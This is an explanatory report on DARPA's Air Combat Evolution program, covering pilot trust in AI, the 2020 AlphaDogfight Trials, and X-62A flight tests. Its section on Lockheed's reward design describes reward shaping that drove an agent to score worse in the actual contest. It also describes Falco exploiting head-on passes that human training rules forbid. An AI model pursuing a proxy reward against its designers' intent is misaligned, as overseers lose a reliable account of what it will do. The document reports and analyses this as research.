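# DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program and the fighter pilot as battle manager

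## What the program set out to change in the pilot's job

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) research program in May 2019 to have artificial intelligence fly close-range combat between fighter aircraft. DARPA is the part of the Pentagon that pays companies and universities to try out military technology well before the armed services are ready to buy it. Some ACE contractors write the flying software (the agent), and others study whether pilots are willing to rely on it. The work began in simulators. By 2024 an AI-flown F-16 had fought a human-piloted one in the air, which DARPA announced as a first in *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024).

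A fighter pilot today flies one aircraft and fights with it. DARPA wanted agents that could win dogfights so that the pilot, still in a cockpit, could leave the flying to them and decide during the battle what a whole group of aircraft, many of them uncrewed, should do. DARPA's launch statement, *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), calls these pilots "mission battle commanders". In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the program's manager, Air Force officer Dan Javorsek, used the term "battle manager". The plan works only if a pilot relieved of the flying has attention to spare for the larger battle and trusts the software enough to use it there.

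### Why DARPA chose a kind of combat it expected to be rare

A dogfight is a fight between aircraft close enough for the pilots to see each other. Each pilot tries to get behind the other, using turns and climbs known as basic fighter manoeuvres. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) traces the art to the First World War and gives rules such as balancing airspeed against altitude, attacking from the direction of the sun and not overshooting the target. In beyond-visual-range combat, pilots find each other with radar and other sensors and fire missiles at aircraft they may never see.

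Long-range fighting has largely displaced the dogfight. Stillion (2015), in *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat*, a study for a Washington defence think tank, assembled a database of more than 1,450 air-to-air victories since 1965. Guns gave way to heat-seeking missiles that a pilot had to fire from behind the target, then to missiles that worked from any angle, and finally to missiles fired from beyond visual range, which came to dominate. The reason is mostly one of distance. A pilot searching the sky without a cue is unlikely to spot another aircraft much more than two nautical miles away, whereas the radars of the mid-1960s could already track one at fifteen. The Economist's *Fighter aircraft will soon get AI pilots* (2020) put the last recorded duel with guns 32 years in the past, near the end of the Iran-Iraq war. (That count leaves out close-range fights with missiles, so it somewhat overstates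 how dead the dogfight is.)

DARPA's launch statement conceded that dogfights "should be rare in the future" and justified the choice of dogfighting by the way the Air Force trains people. New fighter pilots learn to take off, navigate and land, and then they learn to dogfight. According to DARPA, dogfighting improves their performance and builds trust, whether or not they will ever need it in war, and an agent should go through the same training before it takes over combat flying. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), including Javorsek, give the same reason in more practical terms. They write that a pilot has to master these manoeuvres before moving on to harder missions such as escorting other aircraft or suppressing air defences.

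DARPA also had engineering reasons for choosing the dogfight. It is a convenient problem for software because it has a clear objective and a measurable outcome, and the physics of the aircraft limits what either side can do. It also goes beyond the automation that pilots already accept, such as autopilots and terrain-avoidance systems. Pope and colleagues point out that these systems follow fixed rules, which they attribute to a general lack of trust in anything based on AI. In its 2019 solicitation to industry, *Air Combat Evolution (ACE)*, DARPA placed the dogfight between this familiar automation and the more complex collaboration it wanted later.

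The analogy with training is weaker for software than for people. An instructor who watches a student dogfight well learns about general qualities such as composure, a feel for the aircraft, and the ability to think ahead under pressure, which carry over to other missions. An agent that has practised only one-on-one dogfights may have learned nothing else, so its success in them is weak evidence of how it would perform in escort missions or long-range missile combat. A good performance can impress pilots, and DARPA openly wanted that. The launch statement describes the exercise as less about dogfighting than about giving pilots confidence that AI can handle a high-end fight. But that confidence is useful in another kind of combat only if the agent's competence also carries over, which needs separate evidence.

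### Who decides what

DARPA's program page, *ACE*, divides the work into two levels. The human may take the higher one: the overall strategy of the fight, which targets to attack and in what order, and which weapon or other effect to use. The agent handles the details of manoeuvre and tactics. For example, if two hostile fighters approach, the pilot decides which to deal with first, which friendly aircraft should do it and with what, while the agent decides when to bank, how hard to pull and how much thrust to use.

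The agent does this in the pilot's own aircraft as well as in the uncrewed ones. DARPA wanted the pilot to attend to the wider air battle while "their aircraft and teamed unmanned systems" handled individual tactics. The battle manager in the ACE plan therefore works from a fighter cockpit rather than a desk. The pilot is expected to think about aircraft many miles away, even while software may be flying the jet through a hard turn that presses them into the seat with several times their own weight.

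The change is partly one of degree. Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019) noted that military leaders already described the F-35, then the newest American fighter, as a flying command centre whose pilot worked more like a team captain. The idea of the pilot as battle manager also predates ACE. Scientific American's *Future “Top Guns” Will Be Battle Managers Flying Bigger, Slower Aircraft* used the term in reporting on Stillion's study, which imagined pilots in large, missile-laden aircraft commanding swarms of drones. Stillion inferred from the decline of the dogfight that speed and agility mattered less, and that designers should consider giving them up for range, sensors and weapons. DARPA instead kept the agile fighter and proposed to automate its maneuvering.

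DARPA's list of human functions omits the decision to fire. The list includes choosing a weapon, but in a close fight the chance to use it can pass in a moment, while the agent is flying and the pilot is looking elsewhere. Defense One reported that military leaders liked to cite a 2012 doctrine that prefers a human "on the loop" for lethal decisions, meaning a person who supervises and can intervene. A pilot who is focused on the larger battle is badly placed to do that.

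When DARPA (2019) named the entrants for its simulated tournament that October, Javorsek said the larger program should demonstrate that pilots teamed with AI achieve more in aerial combat than either could alone. This is a stronger claim than saying that software can dogfight, and testing it requires comparing pilots alone, agents alone, and the two together. Defense One cited "freestyle" chess as an encouraging precedent, in which people playing with computers had beaten both people and computers playing alone. The parallel is not close, because a pilot in a turning fight usually cannot stop to think about a computer's suggestion as a chess player can.

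### Mosaic Warfare

The wish for pilots who command many aircraft came from Mosaic Warfare, a broader idea about how the United States should fight. The DARPA office that ran ACE had described it two years earlier in *Strategic Technology Office Outlines Vision for “Mosaic Warfare”* (2017). American forces had long relied on small numbers of very capable and expensive machines, which take decades to develop and are a serious loss when shot down. Under Mosaic Warfare, commanders would instead combine many cheaper systems, crewed and uncrewed, as the battle required, and replace the ones they lost. Magnuson (2018), in *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare*, gives an example in which four F-16s face four enemy fighters. The Air Force sends four inexpensive drones ahead of the F-16s, each with different weapons or sensors, so that the enemy has far more to work out. The commander positions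 the aircraft as a football coach positions players. Because there are more aircraft than pilots, the plan only works if the drones can fly without a pilot's continuous attention. A DARPA program manager told Magnuson that commanders "have to trust" such systems and would not use them untested.

### The plan and the contractors

DARPA split ACE into four technical areas and awarded contracts for each separately. The Washington Times (2020) reported in March 2020 that the first contract, worth $10.6 million, went to Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works to scale the agents up to large exercises. By November 2020 all four areas had contractors, which DARPA (2020) listed when it announced the last award.

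| Technical area | Task | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build agents that fly single aircraft and small teams | Boeing, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, physicsAI |
| 2 | Model and measure pilots' trust, and design the cockpit interface | SoarTech |
| 3 | Work out how well the agents scale to large battles with many kinds of aircraft | Dynetics, Lockheed Martin |
| 4 | Supply full-size aircraft for the flight experiments | Calspan |

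SoarTech, a company that makes military AI and training software, measured whether pilots trusted the agents. Its partners included the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. SoarTech had entered its own agent in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated tournament that DARPA ran in 2020 as a forerunner to ACE, but it was not hired to build agents for ACE itself, so it was not measuring trust in its own product.

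The plan had three phases: simulation, then small uncrewed aircraft, then full-size aircraft in 2023 with a human safety pilot aboard who could take control from the agent. Over the same period, the agents' developers were to move from one-on-one fights to two against one and two against two. Warwick, in *DARPA Automates Dogfighting To Develop Pilot Trust In AI In Combat*, described one possible finale, with two machine-flown aircraft against two human-piloted fighters over Nevada. DARPA also intended to use live data to build simulations of much larger battles, in which the pilot would command several drones.

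DARPA first chose the L-39, a light jet trainer, as the full-size aircraft, but later looked for something closer to a front-line fighter. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA to outfit F-16D jet fighter with artificial intelligence (AI)* covered a further solicitation, in which the agency asked industry to convert existing F-16s into test aircraft for AI agents, with a human in the loop and safeguards around the software.

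ACE planned to test the agent's manoeuvring in a real aircraft, but to test the pilot's command of many aircraft at once only in simulation. Live experiments on that scale were left to a later program. A successful flight test could therefore show that an agent can dogfight without showing that a pilot can manage a battle while it does so.

### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

DARPA's documents constantly use the word "trust", which can mean several things. Researchers who study how people work with automation have a fairly settled vocabulary, much of it from Lee and See's review of the field, *Trust in automation*. The review defines trust as an attitude of expecting that someone or something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. For a pilot, trust means being willing to rely on the agent when a failure would have serious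 consequences. A pilot trusts the agent, for example, when studying a map of the wider battle while the agent pulls the aircraft through a steep turn near the ground.

An agent's trustworthiness is how well and how safely it actually performs. If an agent flies too close to the other aircraft in one fight out of fifty, that record is the same whatever a pilot thinks of the agent.

Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. Suppose an agent performs well against one opponent but badly against two. A pilot with calibrated trust lets it fight a single opponent and takes the controls when a second appears. Lee and See call the two ways of getting this wrong overtrust and distrust. Their example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.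 Their example of distrust is some paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

A pilot's confidence in an agent can also be about right by luck. The pilot might trust it because a respected colleague likes it, and would then trust it just as much after a software update made it worse. The literature reviewed in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) therefore counts trust as calibrated only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers usually test this by making the system better or worse and seeing whether people's reliance on it changes accordingly. Asking pilots how much they trust the agent is not enough, since a high score could reflect either good judgement or complacency. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) likewise criticizes much of the research on AI for still recording trust as a single self-reported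 rating, although calibration is a relation between two quantities.

### Calibrating trust and increasing it

In the program announcement, as Defense One quoted it, DARPA promised methods to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" pilots' trust in the performance of combat autonomy. Calibrating trust can conflict with increasing it. If an agent flies safely in 90 fights out of 100, calibration means raising the trust of a pilot who believes the figure is 70, but lowering the trust of one who believes it is 98.

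DARPA seems to have assumed that pilots would start out too sceptical, which was reasonable in 2019, when no agent had yet beaten a pilot in a real jet. Javorsek's remark that October that "warfighters trust things that work" suggests that DARPA expected pilots' trust to rise to the right level as the agent improved and they saw it perform. That may well happen at first. But pilots who have watched an agent win repeatedly in a simulator could also come to trust it in situations it has never encountered, and a program meant to increase trust would then make the problem worse.

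The agency's statements lean towards increasing trust. The solicitation said that ACE "will increase warfighter trust in combat autonomy". In November 2020 Tim Grayson, who directed the office that ran ACE, described the program as ultimately about "developing a protocol for teaching humans to trust autonomy". Taken literally, that makes the pilot's doubt the problem to fix. Javorsek was more careful at the launch, when he said that fights would become harder and more realistic only once pilots were confident that the algorithms were trustworthy within known limits. But his condition was still the pilots' confidence, which is evidence of trustworthiness only if the pilots are good judges of it.

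The contractor, SoarTech, had a brief closer to the research literature. It undertook to measure each pilot's trust from physiological data and from how the pilot used the system, compare that trust with the agent's actual abilities, and adjust it to match, which could mean lowering it. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human – AI Trust*, a trade-press account of the same work, gives the rule for the cockpit: "If the autonomy is doing something it shouldn't, the human should take control." To follow that rule, a pilot has to notice that something is wrong, which takes some of the attention that DARPA meant to free for the larger battle.

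## The AlphaDogfight Trials: evidence from a simulated contest

DARPA's first evidence that software could take over the flying came from the AlphaDogfight Trials, a tournament held entirely in simulation between November 2019 and August 2020. DARPA wanted to find out whether an agent could learn to dogfight before paying to put one in a real aircraft. Eight teams wrote agents to fly fighters against one another. Heron Systems, a company of about thirty people, wrote the winning agent, which then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five fights.

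### From the first trial to the final

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a university research centre that works largely for the US government, built the simulator, supplied practice opponents and ran the events. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) gives the organisers' account. The entrants were Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. There was no prize money. APL staged the events like an e-sports contest, with a studio and commentators, partly to attract companies that did not usually work for the Pentagon.

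The practice opponents ranged from trivial to very good. "Zombie" flew straight and level at a fixed speed, like a cruise missile. "Rosie" changed height and speed slightly on a timer. "Bud" recognised what stage a fight had reached and chose a scripted response. Such an opponent might brake hard when it detected an aircraft closing from behind, so that the pursuer overshot. The most advanced, "AlphaMav0", had learned by fighting copies of itself.

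At the first trial, in November 2019, most of the entrants could barely fly. Javorsek, the DARPA program manager, recalled in Popular Science's *Watch a computer clobber a human pilot* that many agents hit the ground or wandered off and ignored the enemy. Trevithick (2020), in *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight*, reports that the teams flew simulated F-15s in that trial and switched to F-16s for the second, in January. By then the agents' flying had begun to look like dogfighting.

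The pandemic delayed the final from April to August, and APL added an online round in May in which the teams fought each other for the first time. The delay may have affected the ranking. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, said his team was well ahead in April but its rivals then caught up. He was not sure Heron would have won in June or July.

The final took three days. The agents fought APL's opponents on the first day and each other on the second. Each pairing fought 20 times, and some fights started with one side at an advantage. The best four agents then went into a knockout, where each pairing again fought 20 times but from even starts. Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13–2. Heron beat Aurora 17–2 and then Lockheed 16–4.

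Heron's agent, Falco, then met a pilot whom the Air Force identified only by his call sign, "Banger". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* describes him as a member of the District of Columbia Air National Guard with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. He had recently graduated from the Weapons Instructor Course, the Air Force's advanced school for fighter tactics. Falco shot him down quickly in the first four fights, as the two aircraft closed head-on and passed each other. He lasted longer in the fifth by manoeuvring hard to survive those early passes, but still lost. A Navy squadron commander, in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, counted 15 valid gun attacks by the agent and none by the pilot.

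### What counted as a kill

The simulator used JSBSim, an open-source model of how an aircraft flies. An agent moved the same controls as a pilot (ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle), up to 50 times per simulated second. According to Pope and colleagues, who built Lockheed's agent, an aircraft damaged its opponent automatically, with no bullets or trigger, whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide extending from the attacker's nose. (Aviation Week's *DARPA* gives one degree, which is probably the angle from the centre line to the edge.) At 1,000 feet the cone is about 35 feet across, roughly the wingspan of an F-16.

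The damage per second depended on the distance d between the aircraft, in feet:

D = (3000 − d) / 2500

An opponent loses 0.2 units of health per second when the attacker holds aim from 2,500 feet away, and 0.8 units per second from 1,000 feet. If an aircraft starts with one unit of health, the attacker needs five seconds of steady aim at the longer distance and 1.25 seconds at the shorter. These times are only a rough guide, because Pope and colleagues do not state the starting value. They mention fights that ended a single step after the first hit, which is hard to reconcile with a value of one.

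The formula makes a head-on pass very valuable. As two aircraft close at constant speed, the damage rate rises evenly from zero at 3,000 feet to one unit per second at 500 feet, an average of 0.5. The Navy commander estimated that a pilot in a head-on pass has about three seconds to fire. With perfect aim, that would do 1.5 units of damage. Two aircraft each flying at 500 miles an hour would cross the zone in about 1.7 seconds, enough for 0.85 units. If each aircraft starts with one unit of health, a single accurate pass could win the fight or nearly win it, before any of the turning that pilots spend years practising.

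An aircraft lost as soon as it ran out of health or dropped below 1,000 feet, the "hard deck" that stood in for the ground. If neither aircraft had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

### How Lockheed's agent learned

Most of the leading teams used reinforcement learning, in which an agent starts by acting more or less at random, receives numerical rewards for the results, and gradually shifts towards actions that have brought higher rewards. It also has to keep trying unfamiliar actions, or it may settle on the first tactic that works. Lockheed used an algorithm called soft actor-critic, which makes this exploration part of the goal. The agent maximises the sum over time of r + αH, where r is the reward, H (the entropy) measures how varied the agent's choices are in a given situation, and α sets the weight given to that variety.

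The simulator rewarded agents for the damage they did. An agent that cannot yet fly will almost never hold an opponent inside a two-degree cone, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. Lockheed therefore used reward shaping, adding smaller rewards for steps that experts believe lead towards success. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping can encourage unintended behaviour and keep an agent from discovering a better method than the experts had in mind. For their own practice opponents, they preferred to start with an easier task and make it harder by stages.

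Lockheed shaped three separate policies, a policy being a neural network that turns the current situation into control movements. The first, which the team called Control Zone, tried to get behind the opponent and stay where nothing the opponent did could shake it off. Part of its reward came from this formula:

(θ − 2)S − θ + 1

Here θ is the angle between the agent's nose and the opponent, divided by 180 degrees, and S is a switch that goes from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as the agent moves from behind the opponent to in front of it. An agent directly behind its opponent and pointing at it has θ = 0 and S = 0, and scores +1. An agent with the opponent directly behind it has θ = 1 and S = 1, and scores −1. In a head-on pass, θ is 0 but S is 1, so the agent scores −1, the same as if the opponent were directly behind it.

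The other two policies were "shooters". Lockheed replaced the formula above with a penalty of θ to the power 4/9, which depends only on where the nose points. It falls to zero whenever the agent aims straight at the opponent, from any side, so the shooters learned to attack head-on as well. The exponent makes the penalty large even for small errors. A nose one degree off target incurs about a tenth of the maximum penalty, compared with less than a hundredth if the penalty were proportional to the angle. The aggressive shooter earned more reward for hits at closer range, while the conservative shooter earned the same reward over most of the gun zone and so learned to favor a steady firing position over heavy damage.

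Ten times a second, a fourth network, the selector, chose which of the three policies would control the aircraft. Lockheed trained the policies first and then froze them so that they would not change while the selector was learning. The selector's reward followed the simulator's scoring more closely than the policies' rewards did, with small additions for pointing at the opponent and staying above the hard deck.

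Much of the training was self-play, in which an agent fights copies and earlier versions of itself. The opponent improves as the learner does, so the fights stay difficult without anyone writing better opponents by hand. Including earlier versions also helps keep the agent from learning to beat only its latest self. Lockheed began with easy scripted opponents, then added previous versions of the agent, the separate policies, and imitations of rival teams' agents. The agent fought more often against the opponents that gave it the most trouble. Each of the three policies took up to a month to reach its best performance, and the selector took up to a week.

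### Lockheed's comparison tables

Pope and colleagues tested 13 versions of the full agent in 100 fights against each of three opponents. The figures below are wins and losses; the remaining fights were draws.

| Opponent | First version | Submitted version | Version with rewards for gun hits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 58–18 | 64–15 | 58–15 |
| Conservative shooter alone | 49–42 | 62–26 | 38–26 |
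| Aggressive shooter alone | 50–45 | 65–16 | 54–18 |
| Total wins minus losses | 52 | 134 | 91 |

The submitted version beat its own component policies by wide margins, which suggests that switching between them added something neither shooter had alone. In the last column, a version whose selector's rewards depended only on gun hits given and taken did worse, which suggests that reward shaping still helped the selector. However, the versions also differed in how long parts of them had trained, which confounds the comparison.

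The margins are less reliable than they appear. The table shows the first version beating itself 58–18. Two copies of the same agent that swap sides should finish about level, and Pope and colleagues don't explain the gap. Two versions that differed only by a day of training scored 116 and 134 overall. The team then chose the one with 134 because it had scored highest, a method that tends to select for luck as well as skill. All three opponents were also Lockheed's own.

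The agent finished second in the tournament and also beat a graduate of the Weapons Instructor Course 5–0. It took shots from head-on and from the side, and exploited the pilot's mistakes. This result drew far less attention than Heron's, but it shows that the human's defeat did not depend on one company's agent. The two agents had quite different designs, and each swept a highly trained pilot under the same rules.

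### Heron's agent

Heron trained a single agent to do everything, from moving the controls to choosing tactics. Darcey credited the win to this "end-to-end" learning, while other teams had used hand-written expertise or layered designs (Host, *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win*). Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, also said in a live online question session that relying only on reinforcement learning was an advantage (Aviation Today, 2020). Aurora's agent instead combined machine learning, expert rules and conventional control engineering, according to an account published by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2022).

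Heron's 17–2 win over Aurora fits Darcey's explanation but does not prove it, because the teams differed in too many other ways. Heron had itself started with soft actor-critic, but its progress stalled, and in early 2020 it switched to proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that limits how much the agent changes at each update. It trained Falco for about five weeks against a league of 102 agents with different rewards, networks and ways of handling the aircraft. It also let Falco adjust the controls only about ten times a second, which Bell believed made its aim smoother.

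Darcey put Falco's experience at 31 years of flight. Aviation Week's figure of "billions of dogfights" is too high, because the billions refer to time steps of about a tenth of a second. If each fight lasted a minute, 31 years would come to about 16 million fights, far more than any pilot could fly.

Falco's reward depended mainly on how directly the agent pointed at its target and how far away the target was. Nobody programmed the head-on attack, and Darcey gave a plausible explanation for it. As the agents in the league mastered ordinary manoeuvres, they became hard to catch from behind and more fights ended in draws. Agents that fired during the opening pass won more often, so Heron's selection process kept them. The reward allowed head-on attacks because it did not depend on which way the opponent was facing.

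### Why Heron beat Lockheed

These head-on passes decided the tournament final. Lockheed's agent usually failed to survive the first one, although Falco often came out of it with little health left. When Lockheed's agent did survive, it could generally gain and hold a better position. It was arguably the better dogfighter in the traditional sense, but it lost because the fights rarely lasted long enough for it to use that skill.

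Lockheed's figures suggest that Falco won by attacking from closer range. Pope and colleagues found that their agent scored 7 percent more shots than Falco, but from farther away, so each did less damage. It tended to break off the attack inside 800 feet, while Falco kept closing in. At constant speed and with perfect aim, the stretch from 800 to 500 feet accounts for more than a fifth of the damage available in a pass. Bell thought instead that Falco had won through steadier aim, with the Lockheed agent's nose slipping out of the narrow cone for fractions of a second.

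Pope and colleagues suspected that training had made their agent too patient. For part of training, they had given the aircraft ten times the normal health to provide more practice at shooting and evading, and they had not given the agent its opponent's remaining health. Their reward formulas suggest another cause. The reward for hitting the opponent shrinks as the aircraft get very close, falling to about 2 percent of its full value at 800 feet, while the penalty for taking hits is still at full strength at that distance. This would encourage an agent to turn away at the distance where the simulator's gun did the most damage. If so, this is a small example of the problem with reward shaping that DeMay and colleagues describe, in which rewarding the designers' idea of good flying lowers the agent's score in the actual contest.

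### What the 5–0 result shows

Five fights are a small sample, since an agent that would win only 55 percent of its fights in the long run has about a one-in-twenty chance of winning five in a row. The 15 gun attacks to none are stronger evidence of superiority than the score, and so is Lockheed's separate sweep. But Banger lasted longer in each successive fight, and a pilot with weeks to study Falco might have found an answer. DARPA did not let the agents learn during the event, so only the human could adapt. DARPA's commentator Justin Mock, himself a fighter pilot, would not call the outcome definitive. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation*, the agency planned to take the simulator to Nellis Air Force Base so that other pilots could try.

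The most serious criticism is that Falco had the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft at every moment. A real pilot has to work these out from eyesight and imperfect sensors, and can lose sight of the opponent. In *Ready, Fire, Aim*, Browne, Harp and two other Air Force officers argue that the trials skipped the problem of perception entirely. Their claim that the human "had no such advantages" is overstated, because APL designed Banger's virtual-reality headset to give him information that matched the agent's. The headset displayed distance, altitude and the angle to the target, showed an icon pointing towards an opponent who was out of view, and flashed red when Banger was taking hits.

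Banger therefore knew much more than a pilot in a real dogfight would. But he still had to read the display and move a stick, while the agent received the same facts as numbers it could use at once. For this reason *The Future of Air Warfare*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, concluded that perfect data had turned the fights into a test of reaction time. The organisers hardly dispute this. DeMay and colleagues list perfect information among the contest's unrealistic features, and Darcey readily agreed that Falco had a great advantage. "But that wasn't the point," he said. In his view, the point was to show that the technology deserved to be taken seriously. That is a reasonable defence against the charge of hype, but it doesn't show how well Falco would have fought with a noisy radar track.

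Many pilots objected to the head-on attacks. Air Force training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or take gunshots from nearly head-on, because the aircraft might collide. Banger said the agent exploited habits he had formed over years of obeying those rules. The usual reply is that nobody enforces training rules in a war, so the agent had found a real gap in how pilots prepare. Banger also said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take such a shot at an enemy.

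That reply works for an uncrewed aircraft, but under DARPA's plan the agent would also fly the jet carrying the battle manager. Falco took no hits from Banger, but it only narrowly survived many of its passes against Lockheed's agent, and its simple reward, as Darcey described it, did not reflect the value of a person on board. Pope and colleagues made a similar point in favour of their own agent, which they thought better suited to missions where self-preservation matters. They had an interest in saying so, but the final supports their account of how Falco won.

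The gun was also unusually easy to use. *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won* (Pressman, 2020) likened it to a laser beam. Real shells take time to arrive, so a pilot has to aim ahead of a moving target, judge the range and decide when to fire. Bell admitted that leaving out the trigger spared Heron a difficult training problem, since useful examples of when to pull it are rare. The trials also had no missiles. The Navy commander expected that AI with the same cockpit data could take a valid missile shot faster than he could, because the steps of tracking, assessing and firing are much alike, but this was an experienced pilot's guess that the trials did not test.

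The simulation gave the human pilot, Banger, one unrealistic advantage, because he sat in a chair and felt none of the forces of a hard turn. In the fifth fight the two aircraft circled for a long time near the hard deck at 9 g, nine times the normal pull of gravity. The Navy commander had once held 9 g for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge and then gone home for a nap. Falco won without exceeding the limits of the F-16's airframe, but it would have no trouble staying at those limits, while a pilot in a real jet would tire.

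### Sensitivity to rounding

Lockheed's team trained its agent on one type of graphics processor and ran it on another. Identical networks given identical inputs produced outputs that differed by around one part in a million, probably because the chips rounded numbers differently. But the agent acted 50 times a second, and each tiny change altered the situation in which it next had to act. By the end, this had reversed the results of some fights, both wins and losses.

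The team dealt with this by truncating the numbers to six decimal places for the state of the aircraft and two for the control movements, so that both chips gave the same result. This made the fights repeatable, but the agent was still just as sensitive to real errors, and any sensor on an aircraft is wrong by far more than one part in a million. The flipped results show that a single simulated fight is weak evidence of an agent's ability, and that agents need to be tested in many fights under varied conditions. They do not prove that the agent would win less often with noisy data, since they went in both directions. Pope and colleagues named imperfect information and varied simulations as their next steps.

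### What DARPA concluded

On the day, Javorsek was cautious. He told Pressman that the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" and that pilots never trust simulation alone. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he thought that even a perfect system would need about ten years to reach a combat jet such as the F-16. (Test aircraft moved sooner, and Fortune (2024) dates the first AI-flown dogfight in a real jet to September 2023.)

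Seven months later, Javorsek (2021) put it more strongly, writing in the slides of *Air Combat Simulation and Training* that the "competition proves AI outperforms human in aspects of air combat". That is fair if the emphasis is on "aspects", at least for aiming and manoeuvring in a simulator with perfect data. On the same slide he called it "not debatable" that pilots without AI assistance will lose to an opponent who has it. The trials cannot support this, because they compared an unassisted human with software alone.

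DARPA's stated goal was to earn the respect of fighter pilots, and it earned Banger's. He said afterwards that he would lack integrity if he claimed not to trust the AI's fine control of the aircraft and its ability to get kills. This is close to calibrated trust, because he limited it to the skills he had just seen. He also told reporters that the technology could out-think and out-react a human in a "precise, pristine environment", conditions closer to those of the simulator than to those of a war.

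The contest did not test the pilot as battle manager. Banger had one aircraft to fly and no wider battle to run, and nobody measured whether having an agent fly the aircraft would have freed his attention for one. Falco could not have served as his partner either, because it had no way to accept instructions from a human. Darcey expected trouble if it flew in a team, since it might rely on a human wingman to make the same head-on passes and would respond badly when the wingman refused. He compared this with the video game Dota 2, saying that people who had played alongside OpenAI's agents felt as if they were solving a puzzle, because they had to work out what the AI was trying to get them to do.

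## Flight tests in the X-62A, 2022 to 2024

ACE agents first flew a real fighter in December 2022, and in September 2023 they fought a crewed F-16. Both tests used the X-62A, a modified F-16 that lets engineers hand control to untried software without relying on it to keep the crew alive. The flights are good evidence that an agent trained in simulation can fly a real jet close to another one, but much weaker evidence of how often such an agent wins or makes a dangerous mistake, because there were few flights, the software kept changing, and DARPA and the Air Force have kept the scores secret.

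### An F-16 that imitates other aircraft

The X-62A, also called VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft), is a two-seat F-16 that engineers took off the production line and rebuilt to behave like other aircraft. It first flew in April 1992, according to *VISTA*, a briefing from the Air Force Test Pilot School (Thurling and Landers, 2001). When the pilot moves the stick, the simulation computers work out how a different aircraft would respond, then move the F-16's control surfaces to produce that motion. Engineers used the aircraft to test the flight controls of the F-22 fighter and the X-38, a planned lifeboat for space station crews, before either aircraft relied on them. The Test Pilot School, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, has had the X-62A since 2000.

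The Air Force renamed it the X-62A in 2021 and finished a large upgrade the following year, which added three systems, according to Airforce Technology. Calspan, which maintains the jet and helps fly it, supplied a new simulation system. Lockheed Martin supplied the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS), which lets outside software fly the jet, and an algorithm that makes the jet follow a mathematical model of another aircraft. Chris Cotting, the school's director of research, described the result in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*: "We have taken the entire simulator laboratory and crammed it into an F-16."

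### How an agent's commands reach the controls

According to *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025), the ACE agents controlled the stick, rudder and throttle. Search, an Air Force test pilot, explains that even a human pilot does not move an F-16's control surfaces directly. The airframe is deliberately unstable, which makes it more agile but means that it will not return to steady flight by itself after a disturbance. A flight control computer corrects it continuously and treats the pilot's stick movements as requests, and it treated the agents' commands the same way.

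The agents' commands passed through several layers of software before they moved the aircraft's control surfaces. Johns Hopkins APL, which had run the 2020 tournament, wrote the ACE Distributed Operations Manager, a program that connected every developer's agent to the aircraft. APL also supplied the simulated weapons and put the training rules into software. SACS sent the agent information about the aircraft's motion and converted the agent's commands into a form the flight controls could use. The flight controls then worked out how far to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder. Que Harris, Lockheed's lead flight controls engineer for the X-62A, said that agents could command the jet as if it were a simulated model. Developers could therefore train an agent in a simulator and fly it without redesigning it for the aircraft.

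Search writes that the agents received all the data they needed about the opponent, instead of having to extract it from radar or cameras. He estimates that fewer than 100 numbers described the opponent's state, whereas real sensors might produce megabits of data every second. Radar can give ambiguous ranges and speeds, infrared cameras can lose a target against the sky, and a jet's estimated position may drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more without GPS. The live flights thus kept the most criticised feature of the AlphaDogfight Trials, though the agents now had to cope with real air and a real airframe. After the ACE fights, the X-62A made 27 autonomous intercepts using a live infrared sensor, according to *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* in Military & Aerospace Electronics.

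### Safety trips and the safety pilot

Two people flew in the X-62A during the ACE tests. According to Thurling and Landers, the pilot in command sits in the back with all the primary controls, and the front seat is for the "customer", whoever is using the aircraft for research. The safety pilot can disengage the experimental system at any time, which returns the jet to its ordinary F-16 controls.

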